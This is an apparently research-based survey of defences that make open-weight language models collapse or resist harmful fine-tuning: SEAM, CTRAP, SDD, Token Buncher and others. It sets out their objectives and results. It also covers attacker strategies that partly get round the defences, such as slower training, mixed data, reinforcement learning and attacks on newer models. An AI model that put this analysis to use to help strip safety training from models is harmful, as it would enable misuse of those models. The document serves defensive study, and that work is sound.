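*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defences that deny the attacker a harmful model from those that deny the attacker a capable one. Anchoring defences try to keep the harmful loss high, so that the model never learns the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the harmful loss fall but raises the benign loss in the process, which leaves the attacker with a compliant but incompetent model. The paper classes twelve of the fifteen defences it examines as anchoring, including MLAC and TAR, and the other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, as self-destruction.

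The first model to be called self-destructing doesn't meet this definition. The distinction changes what counts as success in an experiment. An anchoring defence should leave an attacked model with a low harmfulness score and its ordinary abilities intact, while a self-destructing defence can succeed despite a high harmfulness score if the model's capabilities have collapsed.

The classification is based on what a method's designers intended, which may differ from what happens in an attack. Some methods also have both aims. SEAM, for example, links the harmful loss to the benign loss and also raises the harmful loss directly.

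### Four ways to anticipate an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues also sort the defences by training objective and find four templates. All four include an alignment loss, which rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones well. Below, A(θ) is that loss for a model with parameters θ, and H(θ) and B(θ) are the harmful and benign losses. A Greek letter in front of a term is its weight.

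The first template trains the model to stay aligned under any sufficiently small disturbance δ:

worst case of A(θ + δ) + λB(θ)

The disturbance may affect the parameters or the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) disturb the activations. They had noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces for prompts it had learned to refuse. At each training step, their method finds the shift, within a size limit, that most damages the refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite it.

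At the lowest learning rate Rosati and colleagues tried, an attack with 1,000 harmful examples raised the harmfulness score of a Vaccine model to 0.28, compared with 0.47 for an undefended one. With 10,000 examples, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. The larger attack probably changes the model beyond the limited range that Vaccine trained it to withstand.

The second template tries to remove the internal information from which a model could relearn harmful behaviour:

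A(θ) − βH(θ) + αP(θ)

The minus sign raises the harmful loss, and P measures how much useful structure remains in the model's activations on harmful text. Rosati and colleagues proposed RepNoise, which trains the model to push those activations toward random noise in every layer. They found that raising the harmful loss alone wasn't enough, because the structure survived inside the network and an attacker could quickly reuse it. In the 10,000-example attack just described, RepNoise kept the harmfulness score at 0.12. However, Zloczower and colleagues report that other researchers overturned conclusions from the original tests by changing details such as the random seed or the training data.

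MLAC belongs to the third template, which simulates an attack and then imposes a condition on the result:

A(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the parameters after the simulated attack, and R is a penalty applied when they lack a property the defender wants. In MLAC, that property is a high harmful loss, but the defender can choose a different one. *CTRAP* simulates a single harmful step and rewards the resulting model for answering ordinary conversation with one fixed word, such as "error". This uses the same template for self-destruction instead of anchoring, so MLAC contributed something to the later collapsing models even though it didn't collapse itself.

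The fourth template does without a simulated attack and directly trains a link between harmful improvement and benign damage:

A(θ) + C(θ)

The term C is low when the link is strong. SEAM uses it to make the gradients of the harmful and benign losses point in opposite directions, so a step that lowers one loss should raise the other. This template is always meant to produce self-destruction, because it lets the attacker lower the harmful loss, but doing so should damage the model's benign performance.

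Each template prepares the model for a restricted set of attacks, and nothing maintains the protection after release. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences from three of the templates (all but the second), and in all 72 attacks the defended model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. In the fourth template, the developer can train the two gradients to oppose each other only around the released parameters. Fine-tuning moves the model away from those parameters, and the gradients must stay opposed long enough for the damage to accumulate.

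## How can harmful training be made to ruin general ability?

The most direct way is to make the harmful and benign gradients oppose each other, as Wang and colleagues did with SEAM (ICLR 2026). Simple arithmetic shows why harmful training then damages general ability but doesn't guarantee a collapse.

### What one harmful step does to ordinary ability

Let g_a be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b the gradient of the benign loss. An attacker who uses gradient descent with learning rate h changes the parameters by −h × g_a. Over a small enough step, a smooth loss changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

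change in harmful loss ≈ −h (g_a · g_a)

change in benign loss ≈ −h (g_a · g_b)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For g_a · g_a this gives a sum of squares, which is never negative, so the step lowers the harmful loss. The benign loss falls if g_a · g_b is positive, meaning that learning the harmful task also helps with ordinary tasks, and rises if it is negative.

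Suppose a model has two parameters, with benign gradient g_b = (1, 0) and harmful gradient g_a = (−1, 1.73), and the attacker takes a step of size h = 0.01 to reduce the harmful loss. Since g_a · g_a is about 4, the harmful loss falls by about 0.04. Since g_a · g_b is −1, the benign loss, which measures ordinary ability, rises by about 0.01, a quarter as much as the harmful loss falls.

SEAM measures how opposed the gradients are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is g_a · g_b divided by the product of their lengths. Here the lengths are 2 and 1, so the cosine is −0.5. A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Training can't lower the cosine just by making the gradients longer, as it could with the plain product.

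The drawback is that the damage does depend on length. For each unit by which the harmful loss falls, the benign loss rises by

−cosine × (length of g_b ÷ length of g_a)

which is 0.25 in the example. With a benign gradient a tenth as long at the same angle, it would be only 0.025. This matters because a well-trained model tends to have a short average gradient on ordinary text, since earlier training has already used up most of the easy improvements. So even strongly opposed gradients may do little harm at first.

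The formula also describes only one small step, and a real attack takes hundreds. Suppose, for example, that each loss is half the squared distance from its own best point, with the same two gradients at the start as before. By the time the attacker has brought the harmful loss from 2 to 0, the benign loss has risen from 0.5 to 3.5. At the first-step rate, it would have risen by only 0.5. The benign gradient gets longer as the model moves away from its best point for ordinary tasks, so each step raises the benign loss by more than the last.

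In this toy model, though, the benign loss would rise by 2 even if the gradients had started at right angles, because moving in any direction from the best point raises it. The weights of a large network can move in many directions that barely affect ordinary tasks, which is presumably why the undefended Llama 2 lost so little ability when Wang and colleagues attacked it. A self-destructing model has to make the attacker's training move the weights in directions that do affect those tasks.

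### SEAM's three loss terms

Wang and colleagues train the model to minimise a sum of three losses:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β L_sd(θ)

The self-destructive loss, L_sd, is the cosine between the two gradients, g_a and g_b, so minimising it pushes the cosine toward −1. The developer doesn't have the attacker's data, so SEAM estimates g_a from a separate collection of harmful prompts and answers, and g_b from ordinary instructions and answers.

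The unlearning loss, L_ul, is the negative of the harmful loss, so minimising it makes the harmful answers less probable. This is the anchoring part of SEAM, but its main purpose is to amplify the collapse. If the model starts with a higher harmful loss, the attacker needs more steps to bring it down, and each step does more damage.

At the rate in the first example, bringing the harmful loss from 2 to 1 would raise the benign loss by 0.25. If unlearning had first raised the harmful loss to 9, bringing it down to 1 would raise the benign loss by 2. A rise of 2 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word has dropped to about a seventh of what it was.

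Raising a loss without limit can ruin the model before anyone attacks it, as Tamirisa and colleagues found with MLAC. SEAM applies a logarithm to the unlearning loss, so the upward push weakens as the harmful loss grows. Like RepNoise, it also applies the push separately at each layer.

The remaining term, L_up, is the model's loss on refusals, slightly misleadingly called the utility preservation loss. Wang and colleagues gave the harmful prompts to GPT-4o, collected its refusals, and trained their model to reproduce them. Many other defences train the model directly on ordinary answers, but in SEAM the ordinary data has an effect only through g_b. They report that training on refusals preserved general ability better in their tests. They attribute this to refusal training counteracting the unlearning loss and keeping the model's internal representation of harmful prompts stable. Training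 on refusals also helps models that weren't very good at refusing to begin with.

The default weights are α = 1 and β = 0.01. Training takes 500 steps with eight examples per batch. The data consists of 4,000 harmful pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset covering 14 categories of harm; the 4,000 matching refusals; and 4,000 ordinary pairs from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

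### Avoiding the second derivatives

Minimising L_sd by gradient descent is awkward because L_sd is itself computed from gradients. Calculating how the angle changes when a parameter moves requires knowing how both gradients change. Those rates of change are second derivatives. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 49 quintillion entries.

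SEAM doesn't need the whole table. Write u_a and u_b for the two gradients scaled to length 1, c for their cosine, and H_a and H_b for the two Hessians. The exact gradient of the cosine is

H_a d_a ÷ |g_a| + H_b d_b ÷ |g_b|

where d_a = u_b − c × u_a and d_b = u_a − c × u_b. The vertical bars stand for length. The direction d_a is the part of the benign gradient at right angles to the harmful one, and d_b is the reverse. It makes sense that only these parts appear, because moving along a gradient's own direction changes its length and not its angle.

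So the method needs only the effect of each Hessian on one direction, and it can estimate that by moving the parameters slightly in that direction and computing the gradient again:

H_a d_a ≈ [g_a(θ + ε d_a) − g_a(θ)] ÷ ε

The same calculation for the benign loss gives H_b d_b, so two extra gradients, computed at two slightly shifted versions of the model, replace the second derivatives.

A single-parameter function such as x³ shows how well this works. Its slope is 3x², which is 12 at x = 2 and about 12.012 at x = 2.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives 12.003, and the true second derivative is 12. With a shift of 0.1 instead, the estimate is 12.3. The error grows in proportion to the shift, as it does in the bound that Wang and colleagues prove:

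error ≤ (ε ÷ 2) × (M_a ÷ |g_a| + M_b ÷ |g_b|) + smaller terms

M_a and M_b measure how quickly the Hessians change near the current parameters. A smaller ε gives a tighter bound in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so if ε is too small, the difference between two nearly identical gradients is mostly rounding error. When the team trained models with the self-destructive loss alone, ε = 0.000001 and values of 0.01 or more either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse. They chose 0.001.

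The bound also divides by the lengths of the gradients, so the estimate may be poor when either is short. As with the damage itself, this problem is most likely to arise with the benign gradient when the model is already good at ordinary tasks.

Computing the extra gradients slows training. SEAM took about 3.1 times as long to train as the same method without the self-destructive term, and longer than five of the six other defences that Wang and colleagues timed. But developers only need to do this training once, before release, and the run is short.

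### Which term causes the collapse?

Wang and colleagues removed each loss term in turn and attacked the resulting models. Without the self-destructive loss, capability scores stayed largely intact, even under attacks that made the full SEAM model collapse. Without the unlearning loss, the models still lost ability, but less than the full model did. Without the refusal training, the model scored close to chance even before it was attacked, because the defence itself had destroyed its general ability.

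They also varied β, which controls the strength of the self-destructive loss. The table gives harmfulness and capability scores after two attacks with different learning rates.

| β | Weaker attack: harmfulness | Weaker attack: capability | Stronger attack: harmfulness | Stronger attack: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 48.7 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 43.1 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 42.7 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
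| 0.1 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 25.5 |

At the lowest β, the model withstood the weaker attack and kept most of its ability, so the other two terms probably provided an ordinary anchoring defence. The stronger attack overcame that defence and produced a harmful, capable model. With β ten times higher, the same attack left a model that did no better than guessing. Raising β further made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the self-destructive term causes the collapse, and that developers don't have to tune its weight very precisely.

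The evidence for the proposed mechanism is less direct. Wang and colleagues computed gradients on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary batches and plotted them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The two groups overlapped in the undefended model and lay on opposite sides in SEAM. The plot covers only one block of parameters in one middle layer, and it leaves out the direction of greatest variation because the groups already differed along that direction in every model.

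Principal component analysis also normally subtracts the average before plotting, so two groups of gradients that all point in roughly the same direction can appear on opposite sides of the centre. The plot is therefore weaker evidence than the ablation. It shows that SEAM separates harmful gradients from ordinary ones, but not that the cosine between them is negative or stays negative during an attack.

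### CTRAP rehearses the collapse

SEAM does not specify how the model will behave once it collapses. CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", trains the model so that when it collapses, it repeats one fixed word whatever the user writes.

The *CTRAP* preprint from May 2025 begins by arguing against selective unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge and leave the rest alone. The researchers protected Llama 2 models with two such methods, negative preference optimization (which trains a model away from harmful answers) and RepNoise. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples and tested them on 500 prompts not used in training. At first the protected models had higher loss on harmful data and gave fewer harmful answers than an undefended model. But their loss fell just as quickly, and after about 400 steps there was little difference.

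One explanation for why harmful behaviour can return after unlearning is that language models are generally adaptable. Unlearning may remove particular facts or habits, but it leaves the model's broad knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn from examples, which an attacker can use to teach the harmful behaviour again. On this view, a defence has to take away these general abilities too, but only when someone tries to misuse them.

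The experiment shows that the models relearned quickly, but it doesn't show why. They may be generally adaptable, or the unlearning may have been incomplete and hidden knowledge that a little training could bring back, as Rosati and colleagues found when they only raised the loss on harmful data. The loss curves would look much the same in both cases. Self-destruction might help in either case, so CTRAP doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

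CTRAP measures collapse using a fixed word, e, such as "error". The collapse loss is the average of −log p(e) over all positions in a set of ordinary conversations, so a low loss means that the model has collapsed. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.9 at every position, the loss is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.001, as it might be in a healthy model, the loss is about 6.9.

The full objective is

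A(θ) + λ C(θ − α g_a)

where A is the loss on the behaviour the developer wants, C is the collapse loss, and g_a is again the harmful gradient. The expression θ − α g_a gives the parameters after one imaginary harmful step of size α. Training looks for parameters at which the model behaves well but from which a harmful step leads toward "error".

The approximation used for SEAM also helps to explain this objective. If g_C is the gradient of the collapse loss, then for a small imaginary step

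C(θ − α g_a) ≈ C(θ) − α (g_a · g_C)

Training can lower the right-hand side in two ways. The first is to lower C(θ), which would make the released model say "error" to everyone. The loss A opposes this because it includes 5,000 ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, which the model must answer properly. The second is to make g_a · g_C larger, so that the harmful gradient points the same way as the collapse gradient. Under CTRAP, an attacker who lowers the harmful loss then also lowers the collapse loss, whereas under SEAM harmful training undoes ordinary learning.

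CTRAP uses the same conversations to keep the released model useful and to measure its collapse. The model has to answer them normally at its current parameters but with "error" after one step of harmful training, and these two goals are hard to balance.

CTRAP seems more sensitive to its settings than SEAM. With 100 harmful examples, the default values of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 gave a harmfulness score of 2.2. Other values between 0.01 and 1 gave scores of 6.0 to 12.2 when λ was changed and 8.4 to 12.2 when α was changed. The preprint suggests that a badly chosen α produces a step that no longer resembles a real attack, and that too large a λ interferes with the ordinary alignment training. The differences are small in absolute terms, and the preprint gives only one score per setting, but they suggest that a developer would need to tune CTRAP for each model.

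CTRAP computes three gradients per training step, for the good behaviour, the harmful data and the collapse. It took 2.8 times as long as ordinary supervised training and needed 6.72 gigabytes of extra memory. An exact calculation would also have to account for how the harmful gradient changes as the parameters change, which involves second derivatives. Since CTRAP computes only three gradients, it appears to leave this out and treat the imaginary step as fixed.

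The preprint's account of the collapse contradicts itself. It reports that the collapse loss rises sharply during later fine-tuning on harmful data and stays low on benign data, and it interprets the rise as a sign that the trap has been triggered. But by its own definition, a rising collapse loss means that the model is becoming less likely to say "error", and a healthy model should start with a high loss. Yet the preprint's sample of an attacked model's output is little more than "error" repeated hundreds of times.

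Perhaps the plot is mislabelled and shows the ordinary prediction error on those conversations, which would fit all of these observations. As labelled, however, the curves can't be used as evidence for the mechanism. This matters because the preprint's three metrics cover only harmfulness and accuracy after benign fine-tuning, not how much general ability an attacked model has left.

### SDD gives the attacker something useful to suppress

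Both of these methods require a developer to estimate an attacker's gradient during training. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose a much simpler method, self-degraded defence, which trains a model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. A prompt about cyberbullying a child, for instance, might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling.

Chen and colleagues took 8,000 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the 14 BeaverTails categories, and paired each with a random answer from Alpaca or LIMA, another collection of high-quality answers. A random answer could occasionally be relevant, as a passage about chemistry might be to a question about explosives, so they used a separate language model to compare the meanings of each prompt and answer, and drew a new answer whenever the two were too similar. They then trained on these pairs with ordinary supervised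 fine-tuning, which developers can do after the original training or after later safety training.

The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes the attacker's preferred answers more likely and the model's earlier answers less likely. If the earlier answers were refusals, the model stops refusing. Chen and colleagues argue that if they were instead fluent, informative passages on many subjects, the attack suppresses the model's ability to write such passages, and with it the model's general ability.

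They express this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that one option beats another. If r_c is the score of the attacker's answer and r_o the score of the model's original answer, then

P(attacker's answer preferred) = exp(r_c) ÷ [exp(r_c) + exp(r_o)]

With both scores at 0, the probability is 0.5. Lowering r_o to −2 raises it to 0.88, so an attack can succeed by making the original answer less attractive. But raising r_c to 2 while leaving r_o at 0 also gives 0.88, so the formula allows the suppression that SDD relies on but does not require it.

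The derivation is also hard to follow as printed. The score is a ratio between an optimal model and the current one, and the maximisation is over the current model's parameters, but the conclusion is that a probability under the optimal model falls. The argument makes more sense if the ratio compares the model after the attack with the model before it.

A sound version of the argument doesn't need the formula. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so if an attack raises the probability of a harmful answer from almost 0 to 0.8, the original answer can't keep more than 0.2. This applies only to that prompt, so it doesn't show that the model will get worse at writing a biography of Rowling when asked for one. That would require the two situations to share enough parameters that suppressing the passage in one also suppresses it in the other. SDD's training data makes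 this more plausible, but its objective, unlike SEAM's cosine term, doesn't measure or strengthen the connection.

Chen and colleagues also offer two theorems. These describe a language model as a set of features and a linear classifier that uses them. Some features predict the right answer reliably, and others, which they call spurious, do so only in some settings. The main assumption is that a fine-tuned model is a weighted average:

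fine-tuned model = λ × original model + (1 − λ) × model almost ideal for the new data

The first theorem puts an upper limit on the change in the model's safety accuracy after harmful fine-tuning. The authors argue that this change is likely to be negative, because a model that suits harmful data has many features that are spurious for safety. The second theorem shows that in some settings the fine-tuned model does worse on general tasks than the original. In those settings, the original has more reliable features and fewer spurious ones for general tasks than the model ideal for harmful data.

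The second theorem is weaker support for SDD than it may seem. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, since averaging a good model with one that is worse at general tasks will often produce something in between. Its conditions also don't involve irrelevant answers, so an ordinary chat model could satisfy them, yet harmful fine-tuning often leaves an undefended model's abilities almost intact. The theorem shows that a loss of general ability is possible in a simplified model, but it doesn't explain why SDD would cause more of it than training on refusals, so the case for SDD has to come from experiments.

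One practical drawback is that a user who asks a harmful question gets a baffling reply instead of a refusal. Chen and colleagues tested a variant that begins each irrelevant answer with a fixed statement that the model refuses to answer and is giving an irrational response. They report that this variant refused more often and defended about as well as the original.

### Token Buncher and reinforcement learning

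SEAM and CTRAP estimate g_a from written harmful answers, and SDD's argument also depends on the attacker training the model to imitate such answers. But an attacker can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each harmful prompt, another model scores how harmful they are, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The attacker needs only prompts and a scoring model. This training follows a different gradient from the one SEAM and CTRAP estimate, so their protection may not carry over.

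*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that harmful reinforcement learning is a more serious threat than supervised harmful fine-tuning because it does less damage to an undefended model's general ability. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on school mathematics problems before an attack and 89.2% after harmful reinforcement learning, but only 33.2% after supervised harmful fine-tuning at a common learning rate.

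Their defence uses the fact that reinforcement learning needs variety. In GRPO, the algorithm they mainly study, each answer's influence on training depends on how far its score is from the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

If four answers score 1, −1, −1 and −1, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training favours the first. If the model refuses in the same way four times, all four scores equal the average, so training favours none of them.

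The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.056 when one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Feng and colleagues train the model to have very low entropy on harmful prompts while it is still giving safe answers.

They also prove that low entropy limits the gradient. For a model that chooses among options with probabilities p, the average squared size of the training signal on its raw output scores is at most proportional to 1 − Σp². That quantity is never larger than the entropy. In the second example above it is 0.02, well below 0.056. If the rewards have a maximum size and the model is still close to where it started, it follows that

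length of the gradient ≤ constant × √entropy

The square root weakens the guarantee, since reducing the entropy a hundredfold lowers the limit only tenfold. The attackers in the paper's experiments also use AdamW, a version of gradient descent that rescales its steps and so largely cancels the effect of a uniformly small gradient. The defence is more reliable when all the sampled answers are practically identical, because the scores then provide no useful direction for training.

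Keeping entropy low is difficult on harmful prompts the developer hasn't seen. When the team minimised entropy on a fixed set of harmful prompts, some of the attacker's samples still earned positive scores within the first ten steps, and training amplified them. After the attack, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.5 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 78.6 without the defence. Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model writes its own answers to harmful prompts and earns a higher reward for lower entropy, so training covers more of the unusual answers an attacker might find. On ordinary prompts, the reward penalises any change from the original model's probabilities.

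Low entropy alone doesn't make the model self-destruct. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of almost 1, the first word of a compliant answer has a probability of one in 100,000, and a nonsense word has a probability of one in a billion. The compliant word is still 10,000 times as likely as the nonsense word, so if an attack made the refusal unlikely enough, the model would probably comply rather than produce nonsense.

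The second part of the method, Token Noiser, removes this order. It trains the model on harmful prompts to give 99% of the probability to the safe word and to spread the remaining 1% randomly over every other word in the vocabulary. The method keeps drawing new random numbers, so the targets average out to an even spread, about one ten-millionth per word in a vocabulary of 100,000, and compliant words are no longer more likely than nonsense. An attack that takes probability away from the refusal should then move much of it to random words, turning the answers into gibberish.

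Feng and colleagues describe this as tying the defence to the model's capabilities, but they add the noise only on harmful prompts, and the rest of their training tries to keep ordinary answers unchanged. The mechanism explains why an attacked model would write nonsense in reply to harmful requests, but not why it would fail at ordinary ones. Their main test of lost capability uses specialist questions reworded to show malicious intent, which a model that is incoherent only on harmful prompts would also fail. Judging by the mechanism alone, Token Buncher self-destructs more narrowly than SEAM or CTRAP.

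The two parts of the training conflict somewhat, since spreading out even 1% of the probability raises the entropy. The method trains on entropy alone for the first 25 of its 200 steps, then alternates between the two parts.

### What the methods need and what they assume

The four methods need different kinds of data, and their costs are hard to compare because each paper measures them differently.

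| Method | Harmful data | Other data | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 4,000 prompts with harmful answers | 4,000 refusals and 4,000 ordinary pairs | About 3.1 times the same method without the self-destructive term |
| CTRAP | 5,000 prompts with harmful answers | 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 ordinary conversations | 2.8 times ordinary supervised training |
| SDD | 8,000 prompts | An irrelevant answer for each prompt | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning |
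| Token Buncher | 10,000 prompts | 800 ordinary prompts | 200 steps of reinforcement learning |

SDD and Token Buncher have a practical advantage because they need only harmful prompts. A developer who wanted to protect a model against misuse in biology, for example, could use them without first writing or collecting thousands of dangerous answers. SEAM and CTRAP need those answers to calculate the harmful gradient.

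All four teams took their harmful prompts from BeaverTails, and all four methods rely on the attacker's data having something in common with the developer's. Feng and colleagues formally assume that the two sets of prompts are similar but not identical. SEAM also depends on benign data, because it trains the harmful gradient to oppose the gradient on Alpaca. Abilities that Alpaca hardly exercises might survive an attack that ruins the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that different benign data might produce a stronger effect, and leave finding it to future work.

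The papers also address different attackers. *CTRAP* considers a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, so the attacker controls only the data. Its single imaginary step is a more reasonable stand-in for an attack in that setting than for an attack on a model anyone can download. *CTRAP* trains the trap as a LoRA add-on, so a developer releasing open weights would first have to merge it into the main parameters, as Feng and colleagues did when they tested it.

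Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the parameters and can choose the optimizer and learning rate, but they define the attack as supervised training on harmful answers. Chen and colleagues allow the attacker any data and any loss function, but their argument doesn't cover all such attacks, since it depends on the attack suppressing the irrelevant answers. Training that also rewarded good ordinary answers would work against the degradation that SDD relies on.

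Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who understands the defence and has the resources to fine-tune the model, but not to do the much larger job of repeating its later training from the start. Token Buncher is designed to defend against reinforcement learning, so Feng and colleagues combine it with SEAM to handle attackers who begin with supervised fine-tuning. They leave out SEAM's unlearning loss but keep its refusal training and opposing gradients.

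## How reliably does harmful fine-tuning trigger the collapse?

Wang and colleagues have tested SEAM more thoroughly than the other teams have tested their methods. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a protected 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for one pass of 250 steps over 1,000 harmful BeaverTails examples that SEAM's own training hadn't used. They ran this attack 20 times at each of five learning rates, with different random seeds, and attacked the undefended model in the same way. The table gives the average scores.

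| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The undefended model kept nearly all its ability at every learning rate, so the collapse at the two highest rates must come from the defence. The protected model also collapsed very consistently, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points in its scores across the 20 runs. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the seeds changed only the attack or also the training of the defence. The difference would matter to a developer who plans to train the defence once and release the resulting model.

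### Refusal at first, then collapse

SEAM's harmfulness scores are low at all five learning rates, but for different reasons. After the attack at a learning rate of 0.00005, the protected model still refused in fluent English when asked about poisons or cracking a video game. After the attack at 0.0001, it answered the same questions with strings of "to", "the", "and" and punctuation marks.

In the weaker attacks, the model kept refusing harmful requests and lost only part of its ability. At a learning rate of 0.00008, it still had a little over half of its original advantage over guessing. Raising the rate to 0.0001 removed almost all of the rest.

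Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers, because their usual classifier tends to react to affirmative words such as "yes" and "sure". GPT-4o scored the protected model at 2.0 or less after every one of these attacks and the undefended model at up to 77.0, so the protected model's low scores are not a quirk of one classifier.

An attacker might try to avoid the collapse by training for longer at a lower learning rate. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly measures how far an attack can move the parameters, because AdamW, the optimizer in the main experiment, rescales its steps. The next table combines the five attacks above with six longer ones from the same paper. It lists the amount of training as this product divided by its value for the weakest of the five.

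| Amount of training | Learning rate | Steps | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 2,500 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 0.00002 | 250 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2.5 | 0.00005 | 250 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.000005 | 2,500 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.000001 | 12,500 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 0.00008 | 250 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 250 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 250 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
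| 10 | 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 12.5 | 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 50 | 0.000005 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The model collapsed in every attack with a harmful training amount of 5 or more, and in none with 4 or less. On Llama 2, the collapse seems to depend on the total amount of harmful training, and a lower learning rate only delays it. The three attacks at 2.5 reduced the model's ability by similar amounts, but the two slower ones produced about three times as much harmfulness as the fast one. Slow training may therefore work slightly better for an attacker, although a harmfulness score of 9.9 is still far below the undefended model's 77.5.

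The longer attacks have no comparison with an undefended model. If they reused the default 1,000 examples, a 50,000-step attack would have trained on each example 200 times, which might damage an undefended model too.

LoRA attacks didn't cause a collapse. In four versions, the protected model ended with harmfulness between 5.1 and 8.6 and capability between 43.6 and 48.6. It lost more capability when the LoRA add-on covered more of the network, as expected if the mechanism was at work. But these attacks failed because the model kept refusing, so they don't show what would happen if a longer LoRA attack overcame the refusals. This matters because LoRA is the method that someone with little money is most likely to use.

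Mixed data gave a similar result. An attacker using a company's fine-tuning service might hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, so Wang and colleagues mixed BeaverTails with Alpaca and trained at a learning rate of 0.00005. With 5% harmful data, harmfulness rose to 27.5 in the undefended model and 5.5 in the protected one. With 20%, it rose to 76.6 in the undefended model, about as high as with purely harmful data, and to 9.5 in the protected one.

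Wang and colleagues describe SEAM's loss of utility here as graceful and say it scales with the share of harmful data, but their capability scores don't show this. The protected model scored 50.9 before the attack and 50.8 after training on the 20% mixture, so there was no measurable loss. The ordinary examples may have repaired the damage as fast as the harmful ones caused it. Even purely harmful data doesn't cause a collapse at this learning rate, so we can't tell from this test whether ordinary data would prevent one in a stronger attack.

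### Other models and unfamiliar kinds of harm

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it results in harmfulness above 10 and capability above 30. They report that no attack in their main comparison met this standard, but three results elsewhere in their paper do.

| Model and attack | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
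| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), rate 0.0001 | 17.5 | 40.4 | 77.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), rate 0.00005 | 12.6 | 35.5 | 78.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2, unseen kinds of harm, rate 0.00002 | 11.7 | 49.7 | 27.1 | 51.9 |

The two Llama 3 results come from a set of 20 attacks, five on each of four newer models. The other 18 attacks failed by this standard, while all 20 succeeded against the undefended versions. But an attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one, so the two successes matter more than the 18 failures.

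These successes are also very modest. The undefended Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 models had harmfulness scores of 26.4 and 30.7 before any attack, and SEAM's training lowered these scores to 6.0 and 6.7. Even after the successful attacks, the protected models were less harmful than the originals, which people could already download, so an attacker would have no reason to attack the protected versions.

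Several other results fall just short of the standard. The 20% mixture gave 9.5, the two slow attacks on Llama 2 gave 9.7 and 9.9, and one attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave 9.6 with capability still at 50.6. On Llama 2, repeated runs of the same attack typically differed by about a point, so some of these attacks would probably meet the standard if repeated. SEAM usually holds harmfulness to around 10 or below, but these results don't show that it stops every attack.

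The move from refusal to collapse was also less orderly on the newer models. As the learning rate rose, the harmfulness score of the protected Llama 3.1 went from 6.6 to 12.6, then to 0.0, 16.0 and 0.0. A protected 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached a harmfulness score of 52.5 at a learning rate of 0.0001, even though its capability score of 25.7 was at chance level. A model that weak shouldn't be able to give much harmful help, so the classifier may have been reacting to stray affirmative words. Wang and colleagues say that SEAM models give uninformative answers even when harmfulness is high, but the GPT-4o scores they cite cover only the five standard attacks on Llama 2, where harmfulness never exceeded 5.5. The Qwen2.5 answers still need to be scored this way.

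To test whether SEAM protects against kinds of harm missing from its training data, Wang and colleagues trained it on seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories, then attacked it with examples from the other seven. The weakest attack worked best, while at higher learning rates the protected model still collapsed, though more gradually. At a learning rate of 0.0001, its capability was 33.7, compared with 25.8 in the standard test. The link between harmful training and general ability carried over to the new categories but was somewhat weaker. All 14 categories come from one dataset with one style of question and answer, so the test provides little evidence about how SEAM would fare against an attacker with, for instance, a collection of technical documents.

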